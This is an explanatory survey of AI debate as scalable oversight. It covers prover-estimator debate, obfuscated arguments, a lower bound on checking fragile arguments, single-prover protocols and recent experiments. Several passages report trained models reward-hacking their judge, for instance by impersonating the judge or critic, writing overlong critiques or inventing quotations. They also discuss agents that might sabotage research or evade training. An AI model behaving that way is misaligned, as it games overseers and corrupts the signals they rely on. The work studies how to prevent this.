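If K is constant, this number doesn't depend on the length of the argument. If the conclusion requires all T judgements to be yes, K can be as large as T, and asking people about every step would take fewer human answers. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the human answer to the disputed question.

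The same method works if Alice has to find the answer herself and then justify it. In that case it covers problems in MA relative to the human oracle, as long as K is small. Barnes and Christiano named this class as the limit, so within their analogy the protocol does about as well as possible.

The drawback is that Alice has to produce an argument that people could have checked from beginning to end, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful system may reach correct conclusions that have no such argument of manageable length. They also assume that the debaters can accurately predict human answers to every question, which may overestimate the debaters' abilities.

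### Asking for probabilities

Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). It is recursive again, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He begins by estimating the probability that the answer to the original question is yes. Each round then has four steps:

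1. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and states whether Bob's existing probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
3. A random draw from these probabilities settles which sub-claims count as true for this round, and therefore whether the current claim does. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
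4. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round, ideally the one where Bob is furthest from the truth.

In the last round, a human answer replaces the random draw. The stakes increase each round, so Bob loses more when he is caught than he gains from misleading estimates early on.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that exactly one of these claims is false. He doesn't know which, so he gives each a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. Whichever range Alice picks, it almost certainly contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.001. If she splits that range into another 1,000, his new estimates are off by about a millionth. Alice would need to know where the factor is to win a substantial reward, and she doesn't.

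### The correction of July 2026

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem concerning the difference between conditional and marginal probabilities. In the original protocol, the random draw settled the sub-claims one at a time, and Bob gave the probability of each conditional on the earlier results. If Alice picked a sub-claim for the next round, the debate continued from this conditional probability.

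A small example shows why this is a problem. Suppose both debaters know that exactly one of two sub-claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives the first a probability of ½. He then gives the second a probability of 0 if the draw makes the first true, and 1 if the draw makes the first false.

But the draw is independent of which sub-claim is false. Alice can always pick the second, which is true half the time. She says Bob's figure is too low when it is 0 and too high when it is 1. If a human then checks the sub-claim, Alice gains ½ on average without knowing anything Bob doesn't.

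Bob could protect himself by treating the two sub-claims as independent. But then both would come out true a quarter of the time, which contradicts his knowledge that one is false. Alice can earn a reward by pointing out this contradiction, so a dishonest Alice could still profit from an obfuscated argument.

In the corrected version, the next round starts from the marginal probability, which averages over all possible draws. For the second sub-claim this is always ½, which is Bob's best estimate of the truth, and Alice can't expect to gain by betting against it.

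### What an honest prover needs

The rules that protect Bob against obfuscation make the debate harder for an honest Alice. If a correct argument has many steps, Bob can express a little doubt about each one, and together these doubts may be enough for him to reject the conclusion. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's marginal probabilities for the sub-claims make him wrong about the conclusion with probability at most ρε. This ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a measure from query complexity theory.

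Suppose Alice gives eleven sub-claims, all of them true, and Bob assigns each a probability ε of being false. If the conclusion requires all eleven, Bob's probability that at least one is false can be as high as 11ε. If the conclusion requires only a majority, it fails only when at least six are false. The expected number of false sub-claims is 11ε, so the probability of this is at most 11ε/6. Bob may also believe that the sub-claims are either all true or, with probability ε, all false, so ρ is never below 1.

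The corrected theorem has two parts. First, if an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at each of its d levels, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small number η. This upper limit falls as she lies more often. The second part doesn't require her argument to be stable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety.

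With eleven sub-claims at each of six levels, there are about 1.8 million claims at the bottom of the tree. The reward for honesty depends heavily on how the sub-claims combine:

| Conclusion at each level requires | ρ | Guaranteed reward for an honest Alice |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven sub-claims | 11 | about 1 in 19 million |
| A majority of the eleven | about 1.83 | about 1 in 70 |

Training has to detect the difference between what honest and dishonest provers earn, which could take millions of debates with the smaller reward. The most natural way to break up a proof is to claim that each half is correct, which gives ρ = 2. For a proof of T steps, the guaranteed reward is then only about 1/(2T), so recursion saves little over checking the steps one by one. The protocol does much better when the evidence for a conclusion overlaps enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it.

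Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested making an argument stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If all the pieces share a mistake, the vote may produce a large majority for a false claim, so a judge who relies on this technique needs independent evidence for safety as well as stability.

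The size of Bob's strategy also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims Alice uses at a time. Size here counts operations, each of which may consult Alice's strategy. The factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about 8.6 billion for eleven, so Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only if q is small. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists by adjusting Bob's probabilities step by step. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

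Prover-estimator debate also gives a weaker guarantee against a dishonest Alice than doubly-efficient debate does. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues note that earlier protocols let an honest debater follow one fixed strategy that works against any opponent. Bob's strategy also limits Alice's reward only on average over a range of questions, so she may still win with a false answer on some of them, even when training has made her honest on most.

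## A lower bound for recursive debate and the ways around it

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a recursive protocol with stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. In their protocol, Bob has one fixed strategy that works against any Alice on every individual question. They also proved a lower bound showing that no other way of checking the same argument can do much better as long as human judgement is a black box. Both results depend on ρ, the fractional block sensitivity of the argument.

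### Measuring how well an error can hide

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, each giving one sub-claim, and a majority vote over the 99 answers determines the conclusion. Alice answers every sub-claim and counts 66 papers in favour.

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. Any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form one, because 49 papers are not a majority. Sixteen are not enough. The fractional block sensitivity at Alice's answers is the solution to a linear program, which gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of at least 0:

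- Maximise the total weight of all the blocks, on the condition that, for every sub-claim, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1.

Every linear program has a dual with the same optimum. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ of at least 0 to each sub-claim i:

- Minimise the total weight of all the sub-claims, on the condition that the sub-claims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

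*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing blocks and hitting them. The programs also correspond to a game of hide-and-seek, in which Alice hides errors in a sensitive block and Bob checks one sub-claim. If Alice picks block B with probability w(B)/ρ, each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ, so Bob finds an error with probability at most 1/ρ. If Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever block Alice picks.

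When 66 papers support the claim, Bob can give each of them a weight of 1/17. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so its weight is at least 1, and ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. When only 50 papers support the claim, each is a sensitive block by itself, so Bob has to give each one a weight of 1, and ρ = 50.

A large ρ means a small error could hide in many places. A single weak point adds little to ρ if Bob knows where it is. Suppose the conclusion also requires that all 99 papers measure the same thing. An error in this premise would invalidate the conclusion, so Bob gives it a weight of 1, which raises ρ only from 3.9 to 4.9. He then checks the premise about one time in five. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), predicts that most practical computations have at least one such weak point, but warns that players debating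 in ordinary language may not know where the weak points are.

### The protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining answers, the number of levels d and a limit on ρ. The rule may refuse a split if people can't easily confirm that the sub-claims would settle the claim, and Alice loses if she proposes one. She begins by answering the original question. Each round then has three steps:

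1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. If these answers don't lead to her answer for the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights tᵢ, and the debate moves to it.

After d rounds, a person answers the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

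Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Then at least one of her answers to the sub-claims is also wrong, since correct answers would lead to the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies in each later round, so after d rounds he has reached an error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, unless Alice has already lost.

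The following table shows this for a debate with five levels and 99 sub-claims at each split. The full tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion.

| Sub-claims supporting each claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | about 30 |
| 90 | 41 | about 2.2 | about 51 |
| 66 | 17 | about 3.9 | about 880 |
| 55 | 6 | about 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |

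With 66 supporting sub-claims, one debate has at least a 1 in 880 chance of exposing a false answer. Running about 2,600 debates, each with one human answer, raises that minimum to 95 per cent.

Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are true, whereas in the 2018 protocol he had to find the flaw himself. The weights are easy to work out for a vote, but for an arbitrary rule the dual program could have a constraint for almost every subset of the sub-claims, so Bob may need a simple description of the rule to solve the program.

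An honest Alice has to answer every sub-claim correctly and also find a split within the limit at every level. If her claim is true but only 50 of 99 papers support it, she loses unless the limit is at least 50. Li and colleagues call this a natural restriction, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgement at every step and would collapse if one judgement changed. Even so, Alice can lose while defending a correct answer. Raising the limit to 50 would let her win in this example, but the judge would then need hundreds of millions of debates to be confident of catching a dishonest Alice.

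### Why no checker can do much better

To prove the lower bound, Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker with unlimited computing power. The checker sees the whole tree, can question Alice without limit, and can ask the human oracle up to m questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The proof finds a set of leaves that would overturn the conclusion but that the checker is unlikely to ask about.

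1. Start with human answers that make the original claim true, and an Alice who defends it honestly. For each leaf, work out the probability that the checker asks about it. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Treat the whole tree as a single function of its leaves, with fractional block sensitivity R. If we draw a sensitive block at random using the weights w(B), each leaf is in it with probability at most 1/R. The leaves in the block therefore have a total probability of at most m/R on average, so at least one block has a total no higher than that.
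3. Reverse the human answers in that block and leave all the others alone. The original claim is now false, but a dishonest Alice can keep saying exactly what the honest one said. The checker notices no difference unless it asks about a leaf in the block, which happens with probability at most m/R.
4. A checker that errs with probability at most ε accepts the true claim with probability at least 1 − ε and the false one with probability at most ε. These differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so m is at least (1 − 2ε)R.

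It remains to show that R is at least ρᵈ when every split has sensitivity at least ρ. For any assignment of probabilities to the leaves, some sensitive block of sub-claims at the top split has at most 1/ρ of the total probability below it. For each sub-claim in that block, the same argument with one level fewer gives a set of leaves that reverses the sub-claim and has at most 1/ρᵈ⁻¹ of the probability below it. Together, these leaves reverse the original claim and have at most 1/ρᵈ of the total probability. Any checker therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions.

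In the tree where 66 of 99 sub-claims support each claim, the hidden set has 17⁵ leaves, or about 1.4 million false leaves among the 1.25 billion that support the conclusion. A checker with an error rate of 5 per cent needs at least 794 questions, and the protocol uses about 2,600. In the tree with 50 supporting sub-claims, one false leaf among 312.5 million is enough to overturn the conclusion.

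The mathematics of ρᵈ predates AI debate. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the definition of fractional block sensitivity to papers by Tal in 2013 and by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan in 2016. Li and colleagues note that the 2016 paper's theory of composed functions already gives the same bound for an algorithm that queries the leaves. Their own proof extends the bound to a checker that also talks to Alice.

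### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers only a decomposition tree that Alice has already produced, although Li and colleagues describe the bound in their introduction as covering the best decomposition of a claim. A claim that 50 of 99 papers support might also follow from one large replication study. The bound for the argument from the papers doesn't apply to the argument from the replication, so a high ρ shows that one argument takes a lot of work to check, but the same claim may have another that takes less.

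The ρᵈ bound also requires every leaf to be a different question. Suppose a conclusion needs a yes at all 99 leaves, but every leaf is the same question. The split has ρ = 99, yet one answer settles the conclusion. Real arguments often reuse evidence in less extreme ways. If fifty papers analyse the same survey, a question about the survey may settle many sub-claims at once. R can then be much smaller than ρᵈ. The bound of (1 − 2ε)R still holds, but someone has to calculate R for the whole tree.

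A third assumption is that the checker must be reliable whatever people would answer. The proof reverses an arbitrary set of 1.4 million human answers without changing any others. But real judgements are related, so someone who rejects one paper because of its method will probably reject others that use it. Many of the reversals in the proof may therefore never occur. A checker that exploits such patterns can ask fewer questions than the theorem requires, but it may fail if the patterns don't hold.

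Finally, the checker learns about human judgement only by asking questions. This excludes any method that uses knowledge of how people reach their answers, including the arithmetization used to prove IP = PSPACE.

The theorem also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it is not a lower bound on human time. If Bob consults a model's predictions of human answers, his questions may take far less human time than the judge's. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would need only one question from the judge on the same tree. But Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion leaves, and Bob would have to check them.

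### Better arguments and a better-informed Bob

One way to reduce the cost is to find an argument with a lower ρ. The costs of the levels multiply, so a single sensitive split can greatly increase the total. If four levels have 66 supporting sub-claims out of 99 and the fifth has 50, the product is about 11,400, compared with 880 if all five have 66. Finding more evidence for that one level would bring most of the saving.

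AISI asks whether there is a general method for doing this. Error correction can turn an unreliable computation into a reliable one if the rate of faults is below some threshold, and AISI would like similar theorems for arguments in ordinary language. Such a theorem would have to deal with evidence that only looks independent and with biases that many human judges share. The debate theorems don't account for shared biases, because in them the human answer is correct by definition.

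Another possible way around the bound is to use what Bob knows. In the protocol, he picks sub-claims without considering whether they are true, though a capable model could often guess. If he picked a false sub-claim half the time at each level, he would reach a false leaf in one debate out of 32, compared with one in 880. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a checker that starts with no information about the answers and has to work for every possible set of them.

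How much this helps depends on the problem. In the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, Bob knows that some range contains a factor but doesn't know which, so his other abilities help little. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might also exploit Alice's computational limits. In their proof, the errors are wherever the checker has the most trouble finding them, but a real Alice has to construct an argument whose flaw Bob can't locate, which may be harder in some fields than in others. Nobody has yet turned either idea into a protocol with a proof.

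### One prover instead of two debaters

Debate also assumes that the two systems are about equally capable and that one of them argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) gives methods by which a single untrusted prover, with no second debater, can convince a judge of the result of a long computation that consults an oracle.

No such method can work for every computation of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which uses a computation that queries a random oracle many times and whose output depends on every answer, so the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. A changed answer may lead the computation to make different queries later, but these later differences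 don't count towards ε.

Their most economical protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a cryptographic hash function, so that she can't change the list later.
2. She uses a standard cryptographic protocol to prove that she knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. This step takes the answers on the list at face value.
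3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be wrong. If ε is 1 per cent and the judge checks 200 entries, the probability of missing all the errors is about 13 per cent. Repeating the protocol reduces that probability. The number of checks is the same whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten million.

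The ρᵈ bound still applies here, because the judge learns about the oracle only by asking questions, and Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness implies that ρ is at most 1/ε. In their protocol, Bob can also choose leaves to check more effectively than by picking at random. In the five-level tree with 66 of 99 sub-claims in support, a random leaf has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being false, while Bob's weighted choice has a 1 in 880 chance of finding a false one. Random checks do worse because most of them fall on leaves that don't support the conclusion.

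Whether useful tasks are robust is an open question. Chen and colleagues begin with the example of a legal contract that is unacceptable if any passage is wrong, so the task as described isn't robust. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make the computation robust in their sense. If a conclusion requires 1,000 correct steps and five people judge each one, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still overturn it.

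Their protocols also require a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas in debate Alice can invent the decomposition as she goes along. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where nobody can write down how to do the task. That case includes much of the work people would want scalable oversight for.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the cryptography. The judge controls the computer on which the prover runs, so it can save the prover's state, ask about one entry, then restore that state and ask about another. The prover doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its next answer to it. Rewinding replaces the fingerprint, and the guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

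Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, using a small classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong output to one in a trillion. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, excluding a one-time preparation step. Seventy-six random checks can give that much confidence only if a wrong output requires errors in roughly 30 per cent of the oracle's answers. In the previous example, errors in about 0.015 per cent of the debate tree's leaves can be enough to make its output wrong.

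### Opening up the judge

Another result by Chen and colleagues does escape the ρᵈ bound. It works for any computation, robust or not, and the judge asks the oracle only one question. But it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation queries it at 2 and then 5. The prover encodes the queries in the polynomial G(z) = 3z − 1, which equals 2 when z = 1 and 5 when z = 2. She encodes the answers in F(z) = (3z − 1)², which equals 4 and 25 at the same points. Cryptographic commitments prevent her from changing either polynomial, and she proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these queries and answers.

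If she wants the second answer to be 26, she has to commit to a different polynomial for the answers, such as 9z² − 5z. The judge then picks a random z, say 10. The matching question is G(10) = 29, and the oracle returns 29², which is 33 modulo 101. The false polynomial gives 42. Two different quadratic polynomials agree on at most two of the 101 possible values of z, so one question exposes the lie with probability at least 99/101. The real protocol uses a much larger field, and one question is enough even if the computation involves millions of them.

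The judge asked about 29, a point the computation did not query. A squaring function can answer that question, but human judgement gives no answers at extra points like this. The same obstacle applies to the IP = PSPACE protocol. Chen and colleagues suggest that databases are a better fit, since interpolation can extend any table of entries to a low-degree polynomial. But evaluating that polynomial at a random point generally means combining every entry in the table, so whoever answers the judge's single question may have to do a lot of computation.

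Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can extend methods of this kind to human judgement, because one would essentially have to "read the code" that implements it. A neural network trained to imitate a person does have code to read, but a proof about the network would apply only to its imitation of the person's judgements. Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption about the judge might help.

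Digital signatures are one candidate. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) describes work on efficient verification with signed oracles, where a signature on each answer shows that the prover didn't invent it. The judge can then check the signatures without asking the questions again. But if the oracle is a person, that person still has to answer every question the prover asks and sign each answer, so signatures don't reduce the original human work.

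### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Debate looks extremely efficient under a different measure, the amount the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the input and the debaters' statements together, to decide a question correctly. The debaters have unlimited computing power and may write as much as they like.

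If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads that name, then 3 more bits for the values of the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with a billion gates, the total is 33 bits.

There is also a simple lower bound on the number of bits a judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all the values those bits could take. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ is at least log₂ n, or 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time reduces the bound by at most about three bits.

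The same trick of naming one wrong gate also works on the judge's own computation, which Alice writes out after an ordinary debate of polynomial length so that Bob can point to a faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads on the order of log n bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the size of the input.

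Proving that any efficiently solvable problem needs noticeably more than log₂ n bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. A problem with circuits of size s never needs more than log₂ s + 3 bits, so if a problem in P were shown to need at least log₂ n + 6, its circuits would have to be of size at least 8n. The record that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n. If OpenAI's unconfirmed bound for element distinctness is correct, 8n would no longer be a record, but bounds only slightly larger than log₂ n + 6 would still be as hard to prove as new circuit bounds. For now, the lack of strong lower bounds on debate query complexity is weak evidence that debate needs few queries, because theorists would struggle to prove such bounds even if they were true.

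These few dozen bits are compatible with the ρᵈ bound because they don't include Bob's work in finding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Bob always knows which gate is wrong. They leave open the cases where debaters have limited computing power and where judges consult human values. In the tree with 9.5 billion leaves, Bob can name any leaf in 34 bits, but he needs the 794 questions in the lower bound to find a false one.

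## Deciding whether the bound rules out debate in practice

Li and colleagues proved their lower bound for a mathematical model of debate, so anyone who wants to reject debate because of it has to answer four questions. Do real debate systems fit the model? Do fragile arguments, those with a high ρ, arise on the questions that matter? Does debate need too many resources at the depth real tasks require? And does debate have to meet the theorem's standard of success? Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give partial answers.

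### What researchers have built

In most experiments, a judge reads a short exchange about one answer and gives a verdict. This is much simpler than the recursive debates in the model.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is right. One model plays both Alice and Bob, and training rewards each role for persuading the judge. The researchers kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results.

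At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for one trained without a critic and 77.3 per cent for one trained on the correct answers. The difference was bigger later in training, when Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. Without a critic, she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so her rewards kept rising even as her accuracy fell. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all her solutions included text impersonating the judge or Bob.

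Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

The lower bound doesn't cover these systems, because they have no tree of sub-claims and the judge reads the whole exchange. The bound therefore doesn't imply that they will fail, so their successes don't contradict it. They have a different weak point, which appeared when Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately, using the correct answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved slowly at convincing the judge of the truth.

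### Widening the gap between debaters and judge

Debate is supposed to work when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Experiments up to 2024 often created a gap by giving the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped in that setting, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters in it. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only protocol tested there in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. The benefits were much less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

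In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge all the information and varied the models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline left out the second copy. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

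| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

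The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results on code, where the pair of models with the largest gap gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested five pairs of models. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

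Kenton and colleagues widened the gap differently, by turning off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Reward hacking began sooner, but letting Alice reply to the critique restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. However, Bob often invented quotations in the debates.

The most direct evidence on larger gaps comes from a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, summarised by Elasky and colleagues, that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. That decline is a reason to doubt that debate will work across very large gaps, though it doesn't show that fragile arguments caused the decline.

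### How common fragile arguments are

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported obfuscated arguments in physics debates and saw them as an important quantitative limit on debate. They thought debate might still settle some questions that people can't settle alone, but far fewer than the 2018 theorem had suggested.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied soon afterwards that the finding was not very discouraging. The physics problems were deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with physics doctorates, so the debaters often couldn't assess each other's arguments. Debaters who were experts in the field might do better. The rules also gave them no way to make predictions and test them, which is how science has settled many disputes that argument alone could not.

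Ngo objected more broadly to how Barnes and Christiano assessed debate. They wanted it to give people access to everything an AI system knows. Ngo considered this unrealistic, since even cooperative people can't put all their knowledge into words. Researchers already knew that debate would fail on some problems, such as breaking codes, so the important question was how many of the interesting problems were like that. Reliable access to part of a system's knowledge would still be valuable, and avoiding a catastrophe requires only enough truth to detect it in advance.

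Ngo is right that one class of failures doesn't make a technique useless. SAT solvers are useful even though they fail on pigeonhole formulas. But engineers have tested solvers on millions of real formulas, and nobody has comparable data for debate. His point about predictions also applies mainly to claims that people can test before relying on them. A subtle error in safety research might not have visible consequences until much later.

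Some important tasks do look fragile. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a social science project, which involves many separate decisions and some unwritten rules. If the agent calculates hundreds of subgroup statistics and reports only the most surprising ones, that one breach can invalidate the result. When a conclusion depends on 20 decisions all being sound, ρ is 20.

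None of the experiments above measures how often strong debaters can find a stable argument for a true answer. The closest attempt is *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which tests prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscation. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long passages, with larger models checking the final sub-claims. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour.

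Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, not just the models' size. But with models this small, it's hard to rule out size as the explanation. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. The experiment shows that a good theorem doesn't guarantee successful training, but it provides little evidence about whether larger models would produce obfuscated arguments.

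AISI treats obfuscation as a problem researchers still have to solve. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer could argue that an AI research agent trained through debate won't sabotage its work. One of their key assumptions is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments. They hoped prover-estimator debate would do this when the arguments are stable enough.

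### The cost at realistic depth

Buhl and colleagues have in mind research tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. Suppose that checking such a piece of work in full means answering 1,000 different questions, at five minutes each. That is about 83 hours of work. If each claim splits into ten sub-claims, the tree has three levels. A much larger project with six levels would have a million questions. For a checker with an error rate of 5 per cent, the ρᵈ bound gives these minimum numbers of answers:

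| Sub-claims each claim requires | ρ | Three levels | Six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least six of ten, when all ten are true | 2 | 8 (40 minutes) | 58 (about 5 hours) |
| At least seven of ten, when eight are true | 4 | 58 (about 5 hours) | 3,687 (about 300 hours) |
| All ten | 10 | 900 (75 hours) | 900,000 (75,000 hours) |

The most fragile three-level argument takes nearly as long to check as the entire piece of work. A company might accept that for one important result, but not for thousands of training examples. At six levels, checking the most fragile argument would take one person more than 37 years. With ρ = 2, checking a six-level argument takes only about five hours, so depth is a serious problem only when the splits are fragile.

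A model that predicts people's answers could do much of this work, and the assumptions in Buhl and colleagues' sketch allow for that. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and using more computation to check them. Asking a model 900,000 questions could be practical for a major decision. But a single wrong prediction, like a single lie, can overturn a fragile argument, so the predictor must also be extremely accurate.

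Existing experiments can't show at what point debate takes too many resources to be practical. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the extra reply adds another round of argument about the same solution, not another level of sub-claims.

### How reliable debate has to be

The theorem requires the checker to be right with high probability on each question, whatever people would answer. Experiments usually require only that debate do better than a baseline, which is a much lower standard.

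*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

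Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant improvement. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from about 51 to 49 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time, and the debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show clearly that their final answers were better than guesses. Weighted voting by several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

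Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. Debate can therefore help people correct false beliefs but still leave them wrong far too often for high-stakes decisions.

The standard in Buhl and colleagues' safety case is between these two. The developer would have to show that:

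- training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies;
- debaters playing those strategies make few mistakes;
- continued training keeps the error rate low after release;
- the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The last condition limits what the system may do. In the paper's example, one copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which the developer resets it. With these limits, a few mistakes wouldn't cause a disaster, so the system needs a low error rate across many tasks rather than a guarantee on each one.

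Their protocol also gives no answer when the only argument for a conclusion is fragile. A developer could accept this if it affected one question in twenty, but probably not if it affected most of them. Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. Besides a way to handle obfuscation, they needed reliable human input and evidence that a model wasn't avoiding certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

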